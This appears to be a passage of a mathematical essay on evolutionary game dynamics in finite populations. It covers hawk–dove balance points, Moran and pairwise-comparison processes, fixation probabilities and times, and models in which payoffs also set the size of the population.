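The balance point is therefore two-thirds of one hawk above the infinite-population value, whatever the size of the population. With 60 players, it is 59.4% hawks instead of 58.3% (7/12). With 6,000, the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point. Fogel and colleagues knew that the balance point depends on population size, but they still tested their averages against 7/12. With enough data, such a test would be likely to find a significant difference even if their populations were balanced around the correct value.

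The shift can be much larger in other games. With the four payoffs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of the general two-strategy game, the number of A-players at the balance point changes by

$$\frac{d-a}{b+c-a-d}.$$

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which A earns 1.9 against A and 1.1 against B, while B earns 2 against A and 1 against B. The replicator equation predicts equal numbers of A-players and B-players. By the formula above, a finite population balances with 4.5 fewer A-players than that, so a population of 20 would balance at 5.5 A-players, or 27.5%. In a population of ten or fewer, B earns more at every mix, so the game is no longer a coexistence game.

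Ficici and Pollack also cite a more radical objection, which John Riley raised in 1979. In a finite population where no player meets itself, a strategy can pass Maynard Smith's test for evolutionary stability and still be open to invasion. Suppose 59 players each play hawk with probability 7/12, and one mutant always plays hawk. The mutant averages 6.25 against the others, which is also what they average against each other. But the others sometimes meet the mutant, which lowers their overall average to about 5.9, so the mutant does better and can spread.

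Riley's objection matters for the definition of a stable strategy, but it doesn't explain why a population of permanent hawks and doves would leave its balance point. Whichever strategy is rarer than it would be at the corrected balance point still has the advantage, so selection pushes the mix back toward that point.

### A shortfall of a third of a hawk

In their own simulations, Ficici and Pollack let players meet themselves. This is unrealistic for animals but common in computer programs that evolve strategies, and it returns the balance point to exactly 7/12. They also used fixed payoffs and had every player meet every other, so the only differences from the theory were whole-number populations and the randomness of the roulette wheel. They gave each player a base fitness of 26 because a hawk among hawks earns −25 and a player's chance of reproducing cannot be negative.

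They ran populations of five sizes for 2,000 generations, starting at 7/12, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The last column of the table gives the difference between 7/12 (0.5833) and the observed average as a number of hawks.

| players | average hawk share | predicted average | shortfall in hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5782 | 0.5780 | 0.31 |
| 120 | 0.5807 | 0.5808 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.5823 | 0.5823 | 0.31 |
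| 600 | 0.5829 | 0.5828 | 0.28 |
| 900 | 0.5830 | 0.5830 | 0.32 |

The averages were below 7/12 at every size, and the differences were statistically significant but tiny. Even with 60 players, the average was only half a percentage point too low. The differences were detectable because each row summarises 200,000 generations, enough to distinguish 58.30% from 58.33% with 900 players. A rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points for the hawk share in a single generation with 60 players, so an observer who counted such a population once could not have detected the bias.

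The bias arises because populations recover faster from too many hawks than from too few. Suppose chance produces 45 hawks in a population of 60, ten more than at the balance point. The expected number in the next generation is 39.9, so about half the excess disappears. If chance produces 25 hawks instead, the expected number is 28.7, and just over a third of the shortage disappears. The payoff difference is 10 points in both cases, but selection depends on that difference relative to average fitness, which is 22 with 45 hawks and 39 with 25. The same difference therefore has more effect when there are too many hawks. As a result, populations spend slightly more time below the balance point than above it, or are further from it when they are below.

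Ficici and Pollack predicted the size of the bias with a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A population of $n$ has $n+1$ possible states, from no hawks to all hawks. For each state, the payoffs give the probability $p$ that a spin of the wheel produces a hawk, and the binomial formula then gives the probability of getting $j$ hawks in $n$ spins:

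$$\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

They started with a population at exactly 7/12, applied these probabilities 100 times, and calculated the average hawk share. The table lists these predictions, none of which differed significantly from the simulations. This is stronger evidence than the closeness of the averages to 7/12, because the model also predicted the direction and size of the remaining error.

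Ficici and Pollack mistakenly treated the result after 100 generations as an approximation of the result after infinite time. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over, so the expected hawk share in the very long run is the probability that hawks take over, which need not be 58%. The calculation describes the long period before either strategy disappears, which is also the period their simulations measured.

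In a 2007 follow-up, Ficici and Pollack limited the analysis to this period and proved a more general result. The average mix can differ from the balance point, even though selection always favours the strategy that is below its balance share. If the average mix is steady, upward and downward pushes must cancel over time. When selection is stronger on one side of the balance point than on the other, these pushes cancel only if the average is shifted toward the weaker side. Ficici and Pollack used this to explain the deviations that Fogel and colleagues had reported in 1997.

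In this game, for a roulette-wheel population with the same base fitness and no self-play, the self-play correction should raise the average by two-thirds of a hawk, but the sampling bias should lower it by about a third of a hawk. With 60 players, that gives an average of about 58.9% hawks, slightly above the infinite-population prediction.

### One spin for the whole generation

Most of the remaining fluctuation comes from drawing each offspring separately. If 60 spins produce 35 hawks on average, the standard deviation is 3.8 hawks, even when both strategies have equal fitness. In 1987, James Baker had proposed a less random method, stochastic universal sampling, which spins the wheel once with $n$ equally spaced pointers around it. A strategy that should get 35.4 offspring then gets either 35 or 36, whereas separate spins could easily give it 30 or 40.

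With this method, Ficici and Pollack found that the population approached the predicted mix from any start that contained both strategies, and stayed as close to it as whole numbers of players allowed. They demonstrated this with 61 players, which cannot be divided exactly into 7/12 hawks and 5/12 doves. With 100 players, the average no longer differed significantly from 7/12.

This is good evidence that whole-number populations can follow the theory, and it is useful to programmers who want to find mixed equilibria. It is weaker evidence about animals, because universal sampling removes most of the demographic noise that makes small populations unpredictable. No mechanism in nature ensures that a group of hawks with an expected 35.4 offspring has 35 or 36. Ficici and Pollack made no claim about biology, but Fogel and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the theory could explain the behaviour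 of real animals. The roulette-wheel runs are the better test of that, and in those runs the average mix stayed within about half a percentage point of the prediction.

Fogel and colleagues were right that finite populations do not average exactly $x^*$, and that the outcome can depend on assumptions the equation leaves out. Their broader conclusion, that the theory fails because populations are finite, does not follow from their experiments, because the update rule would have prevented a stable mix at any population size. Ficici and Pollack answered that claim with simulations that used fixed payoffs and complete mixing, so they did not test Fogel and colleagues' other concerns.

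They also used a game with an unusually strong pull toward the predicted mix. With these payoffs and a base fitness of 26, selection removes about 45% of a small deviation in each generation, compared with about 8% per day in Lu's simulation. At 8% per generation, the same rough calculation would give a population of 60 a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points instead of 7.6. A population of all hawks would then be only about 2.6 standard deviations from the predicted mix, and many runs would probably lose a strategy well before 2,000 generations.

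## Exact results for populations of fixed size

Ficici and Pollack's Markov chain matched their simulations over 2,000 generations, but it also implies that either hawks or doves must eventually take over. Models in which only one individual changes at a time are simple enough to solve for the probability that each strategy takes over and the average time until one does. Under the same rules, a population of 100 can lose the predicted mix in about a hundred generations, while a population of 10,000 keeps it for billions.

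### Changing one individual at a time

Patrick Moran proposed the Moran process in 1958 as a model of competing genes. In each step, one individual produces an offspring of its own type, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The number of hawks therefore changes by one at most, and the population size $N$ never changes. An individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, usually $1-w+w\pi$, where $\pi$ is its payoff and $w$ is the strength of selection. If $i$ of the $N$ individuals are hawks, with fitness $f_H$ against the doves' $f_D$, the probability of gaining a hawk is

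$$T_i^+ = \frac{i f_H}{i f_H + (N-i) f_D}\cdot\frac{N-i}{N}.$$

The first factor is the chance that a hawk reproduces, and the second is the chance that its offspring replaces a dove. The probability $T_i^-$ of losing a hawk has the same form with hawks and doves swapped. A generation is $N$ steps, so individuals reproduce once on average.

The pairwise-comparison process describes learning instead. A randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of another and may copy the other's strategy. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a version of it because the Moran process needs information about the whole population: an individual's chance of reproducing depends on everyone else's fitness. A common formula for the probability of copying is

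$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\pi_{\text{other}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

where $b$ is the strength of selection. Physicists know this as the Fermi function. Individuals with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. With $b = 0.1$ and a payoff difference of 0.8, an individual copies the better strategy 52% of the time and the worse one 48% of the time. At this strength of selection, luck decides most individual changes, and the small bias toward the better strategy only shows over many of them.

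Most of the exact results depend on the ratio $\gamma_i = T_i^-/T_i^+$, the chance of losing a hawk divided by the chance of gaining one. This ratio equals $f_D/f_H$ in the Moran process and $e^{-b\Delta}$ in the pairwise process, where $\Delta$ is a hawk's payoff minus a dove's.

### Close to the equation, but certain to leave it

For a large population, Traulsen and colleagues reduce both processes to an equation with a steady part and a random part:

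$$\dot x = T^+(x) - T^-(x) + \sqrt{\frac{T^+(x)+T^-(x)}{N}}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is random noise and time is in generations. The noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. In the limit, a pairwise process with a copying probability linear in the payoff difference follows the standard replicator equation, at a constant multiple of its speed. The Moran process follows the Maynard Smith version, which divides by average fitness. Maynard Smith had asked which version describes evolution better, and Traulsen and colleagues answer that this depends on the update rule.

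The limit was tested on a prisoner's dilemma, a dominance game in which defectors always earn more than cooperators. Over a million runs, the average share of defectors came closer to the value the replicator equation predicts as $N$ grew, with an error proportional to $1/N$.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove a stronger result for a wide class of games and update rules. For any fixed period of time and margin of error $\varepsilon$, if the population size $N is large enough, the probability that the shares ever stray further than $\varepsilon$ from the equation's path during that period is at most a constant times $e^{-c\varepsilon^2N}$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Halving the margin of error while keeping the same bound therefore requires a population four times as large.

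The same paper proves that if individuals only imitate strategies already in use, and anyone might abandon their own, the population ends with a single strategy with probability one. From any mix, there is some chance of a run of steps that removes one strategy. Because the population has only finitely many states, such a run must eventually happen.

These two results are compatible because they take their limits in opposite orders. Over a fixed period, the population stays near the equation's path as its size grows, but fixation becomes certain if the size is fixed and the period grows instead. Benaïm and Weibull connect the two results by showing that a population near a stable mix stays there for a time that grows at least exponentially with $N$. They note that the eventual departure of a large population may be "of little practical relevance".

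A simulation has to run for a long time to distinguish a lasting mix from one that hasn't ended yet. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) applies the Moran process to customers who choose between strategies in a queue. Ten runs with 10,000 individuals settled around the replicator equation's mix, and none reached fixation. But each run had 50,000 steps, which is only five generations at that size, and both strategies would also have survived that long if they had been equally good.

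### The probability of winning

Let $\phi_i$ be the probability that hawks take over a population that currently has $i$ of them. It must equal the average of the probabilities after the next step, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Traulsen and Hauert rearrange this condition into

$$\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i = \gamma_i\,(\phi_i-\phi_{i-1}).$$

So each extra hawk adds $\gamma_i$ times as much to the hawks' chances as the one before it. Write $q_k$ for the product $\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_k$, with $q_0 = 1$. Since $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_N = 1$, adding up the increments gives the exact fixation probability:

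$$\phi_i = \frac{q_0+q_1+\dots+q_{i-1}}{q_0+q_1+\dots+q_{N-1}}.$$

If the strategies always earn the same, every $\gamma$ is 1 and $\phi_i = i/N$, so ten hawks in a population of 100 have a 10% chance of taking over.

In the hawk–dove game, $\gamma$ is below 1 while hawks are rarer than in the predicted mix and above 1 when they are more common, so the increments shrink up to the predicted mix and grow beyond it. A second hawk considerably raises the hawks' chance of taking over, while the five-hundredth may make almost no difference, because selection would have brought the population to the same mix without it. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* notes that the probability curve has an inflection point at the predicted mix. This is the formula's only sign that the two strategies might coexist, because the formula describes only the final outcome.

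### Why a mix lasts

The time a strategy needs to take over a population depends strongly on the type of game. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring (2006) calculated the average time a lone individual's strategy needs to take over under the Moran process, counting only the cases in which it succeeds. In large populations, this takes on the order of $\ln N$ generations in dominance and coordination games. It takes $N-1$ generations when the strategies are equally good. In a coexistence game, the time grows exponentially with $N$.

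They also found that when a lone hawk's descendants take over a population of doves, the takeover lasts as long, on average, as when a lone dove's descendants take over a population of hawks. This holds even if one takeover is a million times more likely than the other. The average times are equal because every path from one hawk to all hawks can be reversed to give a path from one dove to all doves. The reversed path has the same number of steps, and its probability differs only by a factor that is the same for every path.

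Fixation time can start growing exponentially with population size only once the population is large. Antal and Scheuring computed exact fixation times for a game in which A earns $a$ against A and 4 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. With $a = 1$, the predicted mix is 60% A, and fixation time grows exponentially. As $a$ rises toward 3, the predicted mix approaches 100% A. Small populations can then reach fixation sooner than they would without selection, because selection brings them close to losing B.

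Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, describe what happens in a population large enough to avoid this. The population first settles into fluctuating around the predicted mix. Each generation then has the same small risk of a fluctuation that removes one strategy, however long the mix has already lasted. The probability that both strategies are still present after time $t$ therefore falls as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average time until one is lost. The standard deviation of this time is as large as its average, so one population may lose the mix many times sooner than another.

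For weak selection, their formulas give the average time to the hawks' takeover and to the hawks' loss. Suppose the hawk's payoff advantage is $x^* - x$, which is the case in the standard hawk–dove game if $C = 2$ and $V = 2x^*$. Measured in steps, the two times grow as

$$\sqrt N\,e^{bN(1-x^*)^2/2} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt N\,e^{bN(x^*)^2/2}.$$

The exponents come from the ratio $\gamma$. To get from the predicted mix to all hawks, the population must pass through states in which doves earn more than hawks. At hawk share $x$, the probability of gaining a hawk is $e^{-b(x-x^*)}$ times the probability of losing one. Multiplying these factors over all the states from $x^*$ to 1 adds their exponents, which total $bN(1-x^*)^2/2$ in size, or $bN$ times the area of a triangle with base and height $1-x^*$. This total is the barrier to the hawks' takeover. The same argument in the other direction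 gives a barrier of $bN(x^*)^2/2$ to their loss.

### An example with 80% hawks

In this example, $x^* = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$. The barriers differ because the predicted mix is closer to all hawks than to all doves. The table also gives the average time for a population that starts at the predicted mix to be taken over by one strategy under the pairwise process, calculated from the standard formulas. The last column gives the average time if both strategies always earned the same payoff.

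| population size | barrier to hawks' takeover | barrier to hawks' loss | generations to fixation | generations without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 3.2 | about 110 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 32 | about 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 320 | about 25 billion | 10,000 |

With 100 individuals, selection does little to preserve the mix. It removes only about 0.8% of a small deviation per generation, a tenth of the daily rate in Lu's simulation, so the doves usually disappear before selection has much effect. With 1,000, the mix lasts only about 50% longer than it would by chance alone. With 10,000, a population has roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of losing a strategy within a million generations.

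The spread of the mix explains the jump. The hawk share has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{bN}$ around $x^*$, which is 3.2 percentage points for 10,000 individuals. A population of all hawks is then 6.3 standard deviations from $x^*$, and one of all doves is 25. Each barrier is half the square of the corresponding distance in standard deviations. For 100 individuals, the standard deviation is 32 percentage points, more than the 20 points between $x^*$ and all hawks, so the population never settles around the mix.

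In small populations, the time until one strategy takes over grows much more slowly with $N$ than exponentially. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008) derives the first-order effect of selection on the time a single individual's strategy needs to take over, given that it does. Without selection, this takes $2(N-1)$ generations under the pairwise process, twice as long as in the Moran process, because half of all comparisons between a hawk and a dove change nothing. For a population of 100 in this example, selection adds about 28% to that time under the paper's approximation.

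The average time also depends heavily on $b$, which nobody is likely to know precisely for a real population. If $b$ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the barrier at 10,000 individuals would fall from 20 to 10, and the average time would fall from 25 billion generations to about 3.4 million. The barrier depends on the product of selection strength and population size, so doubling the population to 20,000 would bring it back to 20.

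The fixation formula also gives the winner. With 100 individuals, the starting mix matters:

| hawks at the start, out of 100 | chance that hawks take over |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 80 | 95% |

With 10,000 individuals, a lone hawk's descendants still have only about an 8% chance of taking over the population, because the first few can easily die out. If the population starts with 100 hawks, or 1% of the total, the chance that hawks eventually take over is better than 99.9%, and starting with more hardly changes it. Once the population has reached the predicted mix, the odds against doves taking over are about $10^{130}$ to 1. As in Lu's simulation, the risk of losing a type comes from starting with only a handful of its members.

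### The lower edge of the valley

Chalub and Souza (2026, first posted in December 2025 and revised in July 2026) show in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* that such a lopsided outcome is the rule. In two-player coexistence games, the Moran process in a large population has the same long-run behaviour as the replicator equation only when $x^*$ is exactly one half. For any other predicted mix, one strategy is almost certain to win in the end unless it starts out extremely rare.

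Their explanation uses a quantity they call the fitness potential:

$$V(x) = -\int_0^x \Delta(s)\,ds,$$

where $\Delta(s)$ is the first strategy's fitness advantage when its share is $s$. (This $V$ is unrelated to the value of the resource.) In a coexistence game, the potential has the shape of a valley with its lowest point at $x^*$. Under the replicator equation, the population runs down to the bottom and stays there. In a finite population, chance moves it up and down the slopes until it leaves over one edge, and an edge that is even slightly lower than the other is a far more likely exit.

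The edges are equally high only if the bottom is halfway between them. For a payoff difference of $x^*-x$, the all-dove edge is $(x^*)^2/2$ above the bottom and the all-hawk edge is $(1-x^*)^2/2$ above it. Multiplying these heights by $bN$ gives the two barriers. The game fixes the difference in height, but the effect of that difference on the odds grows exponentially with $bN$.

In a large population, the fixation probability is approximately

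$$\phi(x) = \frac{\int_0^x e^{2V(s)/\kappa}\,ds}{\int_0^1 e^{2V(s)/\kappa}\,ds},$$

where $\kappa$ becomes small as the population grows. In the example with 80% hawks, $2/\kappa = bN$. When $\kappa$ is small, nearly all of the integral comes from the highest point of the potential, which for $x^* = 0.8$ is the all-dove edge at $x = 0$. A start with even a small share of hawks already has most of the integral behind it, so $\phi$ is close to 1. If $x^*$ is below one half, the highest point is at $x = 1$, and $\phi$ stays close to 0 until almost everyone is a hawk.

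At intermediate population sizes, it can be uncertain which strategy will win. With $x^* = 0.55$ and again $b = 0.1$, hawks in a population of 400 eventually win about 85% of the time from the predicted mix, and between 81% and 89% of the time from any start between 20% and 90% hawks. Chalub and Souza call such a flat stretch a plateau. The plateau shows that most populations reach the predicted mix before either strategy wins, and that their starting mix then no longer affects which one does. In a population of 10,000, the plateau rises to practically 100%. When $x^*$ is exactly one half, the plateau stays at 50% in populations of any size.

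Even a computer's rounding errors can break an exact tie between the edges. Chalub and Souza evaluated the exact fixation formula for a symmetric four-player game, starting from equal numbers of both types. By symmetry, the fixation probability must be one half, but their straightforward programs in two languages gave results that approached zero as the population grew, because rounding had made one edge very slightly higher than the other.

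If individuals interact in larger groups, the two sides of the valley can have different shapes, so its edges can be at the same height even when its bottom is off centre. Groups of three are enough for this when the mix at the bottom is strictly between one third and two thirds. The necessary group size grows without limit as that mix approaches zero or one.

### Who wins is a separate question from when

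Chalub and Souza state that they study fixation probabilities rather than how the process develops over time. A strategy that is almost certain to take over can still need billions of generations to do so. In the example with 10,000 individuals, hawks are practically certain to take over eventually, but at any time in the first million generations the population would almost always be close to 80% hawks, as the replicator equation predicts.

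They nevertheless suggest that lasting mixes of types are rare except possibly in populations of intermediate size, and that this may help explain why large natural populations have less genetic diversity than theory predicts. The waiting times are evidence against this, because both barriers rise with $N$ for fixed payoffs and selection strength. A larger population therefore keeps its mix longer, even though it is more certain which type will eventually win.

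Chalub and Souza assume that selection weakens as the population grows, but more slowly than $1/N$, so the conclusion still holds. If $b$ falls as $1/\sqrt N$, for example, the lower barrier for an 80% mix is $0.02\sqrt N$, which is 2 for ten thousand individuals and 20 for a million. Their evidence on how long mixes last comes from a population of 100, in which mixes near one half last longest. This agrees with the example above, in which an 80% mix at that size lasts barely longer than it would by chance alone, but it cannot show what happens in large populations.

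The rule that the more common strategy wins also depends on selection being weak or on the pairwise process with the Fermi function. It fails under the Moran process for the hawk–dove game that the Fogels and Ficici and Pollack simulated. The predicted mix is 58% hawks, so by this rule hawks should eventually win. But with Ficici and Pollack's base fitness of 26, a hawk among hawks has a fitness of 1 and a lone dove among them has a fitness of 26, so the last few doves are extremely hard to remove. By contrast, a lone hawk among doves is less than twice as fit as they are. For 60 players who start at the predicted mix, with self-play allowed, the exact formula gives the hawks less than a 1% chance of taking over. Under the pairwise process, the same payoffs favour the hawks.

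Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, handle such cases by replacing the payoff difference in the barrier with the logarithm of $T^+/T^-$. This allows for selection of any strength and for several update rules, and their results agree closely with numerical calculations. The more common approximation treats the noise around the mix as a bell curve. Mobilia and Assaf show that it can misjudge fixation by an exponentially large factor when selection is strong, because fixation depends on the extreme tail of the distribution.

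### A population that cannot die out

None of these models can produce a collapse. In the Moran process, each birth replaces one individual and only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters, so cutting every individual's fitness by 90% would not change the population's course. The pairwise process has no births or deaths. If hawks take over in these models, a population of $N$ hawks therefore persists indefinitely, whereas in Lu's community a population of hawks would die out by the next evening.

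The assumption of fixed size also affects the waiting times, because both barriers are proportional to $N$. Fixation becomes less likely as a population grows with both strategies present. In the example, if the population falls from 10,000 to 100, its lower barrier drops from 20 to 0.2, and if it stays small for a hundred generations, it will probably lose its doves. The estimate of 25 billion generations applies only to a population that stays near 10,000.

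## When the game also sets the size of the population

Contests between animals can change the size of a population as well as its mix of strategies, because some animals die in fights and others lose the food they need to breed. The replicator equation still predicts the mix in some populations of changing size, but in others the same payoffs lead to a different mix, the loss of one strategy or the collapse of the population.

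### Changes in size that leave the mix alone

Suppose that two strategies have background growth rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and that each encounter raises or lowers an individual's growth rate by an amount given in a payoff table. For a population of size $N$, Tarnita and Traulsen derive the change in the first strategy's share $x$:

$$\dot x = N\,x(1-x)\left[\frac{r_1-r_2}{N} + f_1 - f_2\right],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the average effects of an encounter on each strategy. If the background rates are equal, the fraction vanishes and leaves the replicator equation at a speed proportional to $N$, which is the equivalence that Hofbauer and Sigmund described. The fraction also becomes negligible in a population that grows without limit. In a bounded population with unequal rates it remains, and nobody can predict $x$ without also tracking $N$.

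Even when the shares obey the replicator equation, the population may die out before it reaches $x^*$. In a model by Huang and colleagues, encounters produce births at rates given by the payoffs, and crowding affects everyone equally. The shares follow the replicator equation, again at a speed proportional to $N$. But a population with only one strategy dies out if it starts below a certain size and grows without limit if it starts above it. A mixed population that is dying out changes its mix more and more slowly, so it can disappear before reaching $x^*$.

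Payoffs can also determine how well each strategy tolerates crowding. Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak (2013), in *Density games*, use the equation

$$\dot n_i = r_i\,n_i\left(1-\frac{N}{K_i}\right),$$

where $K_i$, the carrying capacity for strategy $i$, is its average payoff against the current mix. Both strategies stop growing when $K_1 = K_2 = N$. Their payoffs are then equal, which is also the condition for balance under the replicator equation, so the predicted mix is the same. It is always stable in a coexistence game if the two growth rates are equal. If they differ enough, some payoff tables make it unstable, and the numbers of both strategies rise and fall in a lasting cycle around it.

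### Payoffs that determine who dies

Huang and colleagues built a model in which the carrying capacity follows from the game. Their individuals are of two types, X and Y. Each one reproduces at rate $\lambda$ and dies of background causes at rate $\mu$, and these rates are usually the same for both types. Individuals also meet in pairs and compete, which can kill one of them. The rates of these deaths are the inverses of the payoffs:

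| who dies | in competition with | rate per pair |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | $1/(aM)$ |
| X | Y | $1/(bM)$ |
| Y | X | $1/(cM)$ |
| Y | Y | $1/(dM)$ |

A high payoff thus means a good chance of surviving competition. Competition is rarer when the constant $M$ is larger, so a larger $M$ supports a larger population. When the population size is far below $M$, nearly all events are births and background deaths. As the population grows, competition becomes common and eventually stops the growth.

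In a large population, random variation averages out and the numbers $n_X$ and $n_Y$ follow Lotka–Volterra equations:

$$\dot n_X = n_X\left(r - \frac{n_X}{aM} - \frac{n_Y}{bM}\right), \qquad \dot n_Y = n_Y\left(r - \frac{n_X}{cM} - \frac{n_Y}{dM}\right),$$

where $r = \lambda - \mu$. If X lives alone, it stops growing at $aMr$ individuals, and Y alone stops at $dMr$. The carrying capacity therefore depends on how a type fares against itself and on how fast it breeds. In the usual logistic equation, by contrast, growth rate and carrying capacity are separate numbers that the modeller chooses. In a coexistence game, setting both brackets to zero gives the numbers at which the two types live together:

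$$n_X = \frac{ac(b-d)}{bc-ad}\,Mr, \qquad n_Y = \frac{bd(c-a)}{bc-ad}\,Mr.$$

In one example, the replicator equation predicts equal shares of X and Y, but this model settles at 10/13 X, or about 77%. Huang and colleagues report carrying capacities of 1,000 for X and 500 for Y, which fit these two mixes only if the payoffs are $a = 1$, $b = 0.75$, $c = 1.25$ and $d = 0.5$. This is a hawk–dove game in which X is the dove. The population settles at about 714 doves and 214 hawks, or about 929 in total before rounding each count.

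Taking the inverse of a payoff exaggerates differences between low payoffs, which explains the doves' gain more directly than Huang and colleagues' suggestion that doves gain because the mixed population is smaller than a population of doves alone. Against a hawk, a dove earns 0.75 and a hawk 0.5. Against a dove, a hawk earns 1.25 and a dove 1. Both differences are 0.25, so the two advantages balance when doves and hawks are equally common. The corresponding death rates, leaving out $M$, are 1.33 and 2 against a hawk, and 0.8 and 1 against a dove. The dove's advantage against hawks is now 0.67 and the hawk's advantage against doves only 0.2, so they balance when doves outnumber hawks 10 to 3.

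A model in *Replicator Kinetics* (Blok, 2013) provides a way to check this explanation. Competition also kills in this model, but the death rate is a constant minus the payoff. That preserves the differences between payoffs, and the predicted mix stays the same. The table applies three rules to the same hawk–dove payoffs. Each row is scaled so that doves alone would number 1,000, and the constant in Blok's rule is 2.

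| how payoffs act | hawks alone | both together | share of doves |
|---|---|---|---|
| death rate is 1/payoff (Huang and colleagues) | 500 | 929 | 77% |
| death rate is 2 − payoff (Blok) | 667 | 889 | 50% |
| payoff sets the carrying capacity (Novak and colleagues) | 500 | 875 | 50% |

The mixed population is smaller than a population of doves in all three rows, but the mix shifts in only one, so a changing population size does not explain the shift. The replicator equation correctly predicts the mix in Huang and colleagues' model if the payoffs in the equation are the negatives of the death rates, because both types have the same background growth rate.

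Unequal growth rates can move the mix just as far. In the same example, $r$ is 0.5 for both types. If $r$ were 0.6 for hawks, the equations would settle at equal numbers of hawks and doves, and if it were 0.75, the doves would die out. A researcher who knew the exact payoffs but missed this difference in growth rates would predict the wrong mix.

### A thousand cooperators and a few defectors

The shift can be much larger when one payoff is close to zero. Huang and colleagues give the example of a snowdrift game in which two drivers need to clear a road. A cleared road adds 1.5 to each driver's payoff, and the work of clearing it subtracts 1, split equally between those who do it. Two cooperators therefore get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0.5 and the defector gets 1.5. Two defectors stay stuck and get almost nothing, set at 0.05 each in the model.

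For these payoffs, the replicator equation predicts

$$x^* = \frac{0.05-0.5}{1-0.5-1.5+0.05} \approx 0.47,$$

or about 47% cooperators. With $M = 2{,}000$ and $r = 0.5$, Huang and colleagues' model settles at about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, which is 98% cooperators. A payoff of 0.05 becomes a death rate of 20, ten times the next highest, so defectors must be rare enough to hardly ever meet each other.

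This result depends heavily on the exact payoff to two defectors, which matters little in the original game. If two defectors earned 0.1 instead of 0.05, the model would have 38 defectors instead of 18, while the replicator prediction would move only from 47% to 44% cooperators. Adding 10 to all four payoffs would not change the replicator prediction, but it would lower this model's share of cooperators to 52%. The example shows that selection through deaths can produce a very different mix, but concluding that snowdrift games in nature have 98% cooperators would require evidence that deaths rise as the inverse of the payoff.

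Because there are so few defectors, they could also die out by chance. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the rates that Huang and colleagues use in another example with the same growth rate. If the number of cooperators stays near 964, a rough calculation shows that the number of defectors would have a standard deviation of about 8. The defectors would die out after about 90 average lifetimes, even though selection increases their number whenever it falls below 18. The number of cooperators would then return to about 1,000, until a mutation or a newcomer reintroduced defection.

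### Collapse in two steps

In Huang and colleagues' model, even a strategy that has taken over will eventually die out, because extinction of the whole population is the only absorbing state. In a coexistence game, this usually happens in two steps. First, one type dies out by chance, typically the one that is rarer in the mix. The other type then moves to its own carrying capacity and has the extinction risk of a population of that size.

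Huang and colleagues show three runs of a coexistence game that began with ten individuals of each type. In one run, X disappeared first and Y became more numerous than it had been alongside X. In another, Y disappeared and X outgrew the earlier combined population. In the third, both types died out early. Huang and colleagues also simulated a game in which X always does better than Y, starting with one X and nine Y. In one run, the X lineage died out, and the Y population, whose carrying capacity was only 25, died out soon after.

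The length of the second step depends on both the carrying capacity $K$ and the growth rate. A standard approximation for a single type under these rules is that the average time to extinction grows roughly as

$$e^{gK}, \qquad g = 1 - \frac{\mu}{\lambda-\mu}\ln\frac{\lambda}{\mu}.$$

With a birth rate of 0.6, $g$ is about 0.64 if the background death rate is 0.1, but only 0.09 if it is 0.5. At a carrying capacity of 100, the exponent is 64 with the lower death rate and about 9 with the higher one, so the expected survival time is more than twenty orders of magnitude shorter with the higher death rate. Slow growth keeps a population small for longer after a chance decline, so another decline is more likely to occur before it recovers.

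In this model, slow growth also reduces the carrying capacity, since $K = aMr$. If $M$ stays the same, cutting $r$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces a population of 100 to 20, and the exponent falls from 64 to less than 2. The risk of extinction is greatest at the start. The formula from Fowler used above for Lu's birds gives ten founders with these slower growth rates about a 16% chance of dying out before competition matters.

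Two populations with the same net growth rate can also face different risks of extinction. Frequent births and background deaths that nearly cancel produce more demographic noise than a few births with hardly any deaths. Huang and colleagues point out that a simulation must therefore keep births and deaths separate. If it lowers the birth rate to account for background deaths, competition is the only remaining cause of death, so the last individual can never die.

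### How selection can shrink a population

In Huang and colleagues' model, Y can invade a population of X whenever $c > a$, which means that Y does better against X than X does against itself. The formulas for the mixed population imply that its total is lower than that of X alone whenever $b < a$. In a hawk–dove game, both conditions hold, because a dove earns less against a hawk than against another dove. (The paper's text and supplement give conflicting versions of the second condition, but the formulas settle it.)

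The decline can continue after the invasion. With payoffs of $a = 1$, $b = 0.55$, $c = 2$ and $d = 0.5$, and $Mr = 1{,}000$, a population of doves alone numbers 1,000. Hawks then spread until there are about 167 doves and 458 hawks, or 625 in total. The doves are now the smaller group and more likely to disappear by chance, which would leave 500 hawks. Selection and chance together would have halved both the population and the exponent in the formula for its survival time.

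Whether hawks can get this far depends mainly on how often they die in competition with doves. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (Czuppon and Traulsen, 2018) examines the chance that a new type takes over in the same kind of model. When selection is weak, that chance depends most on how often the new type dies in competition with the residents. Competition within the new type matters less, although it determines how many individuals remain after the new type takes over.

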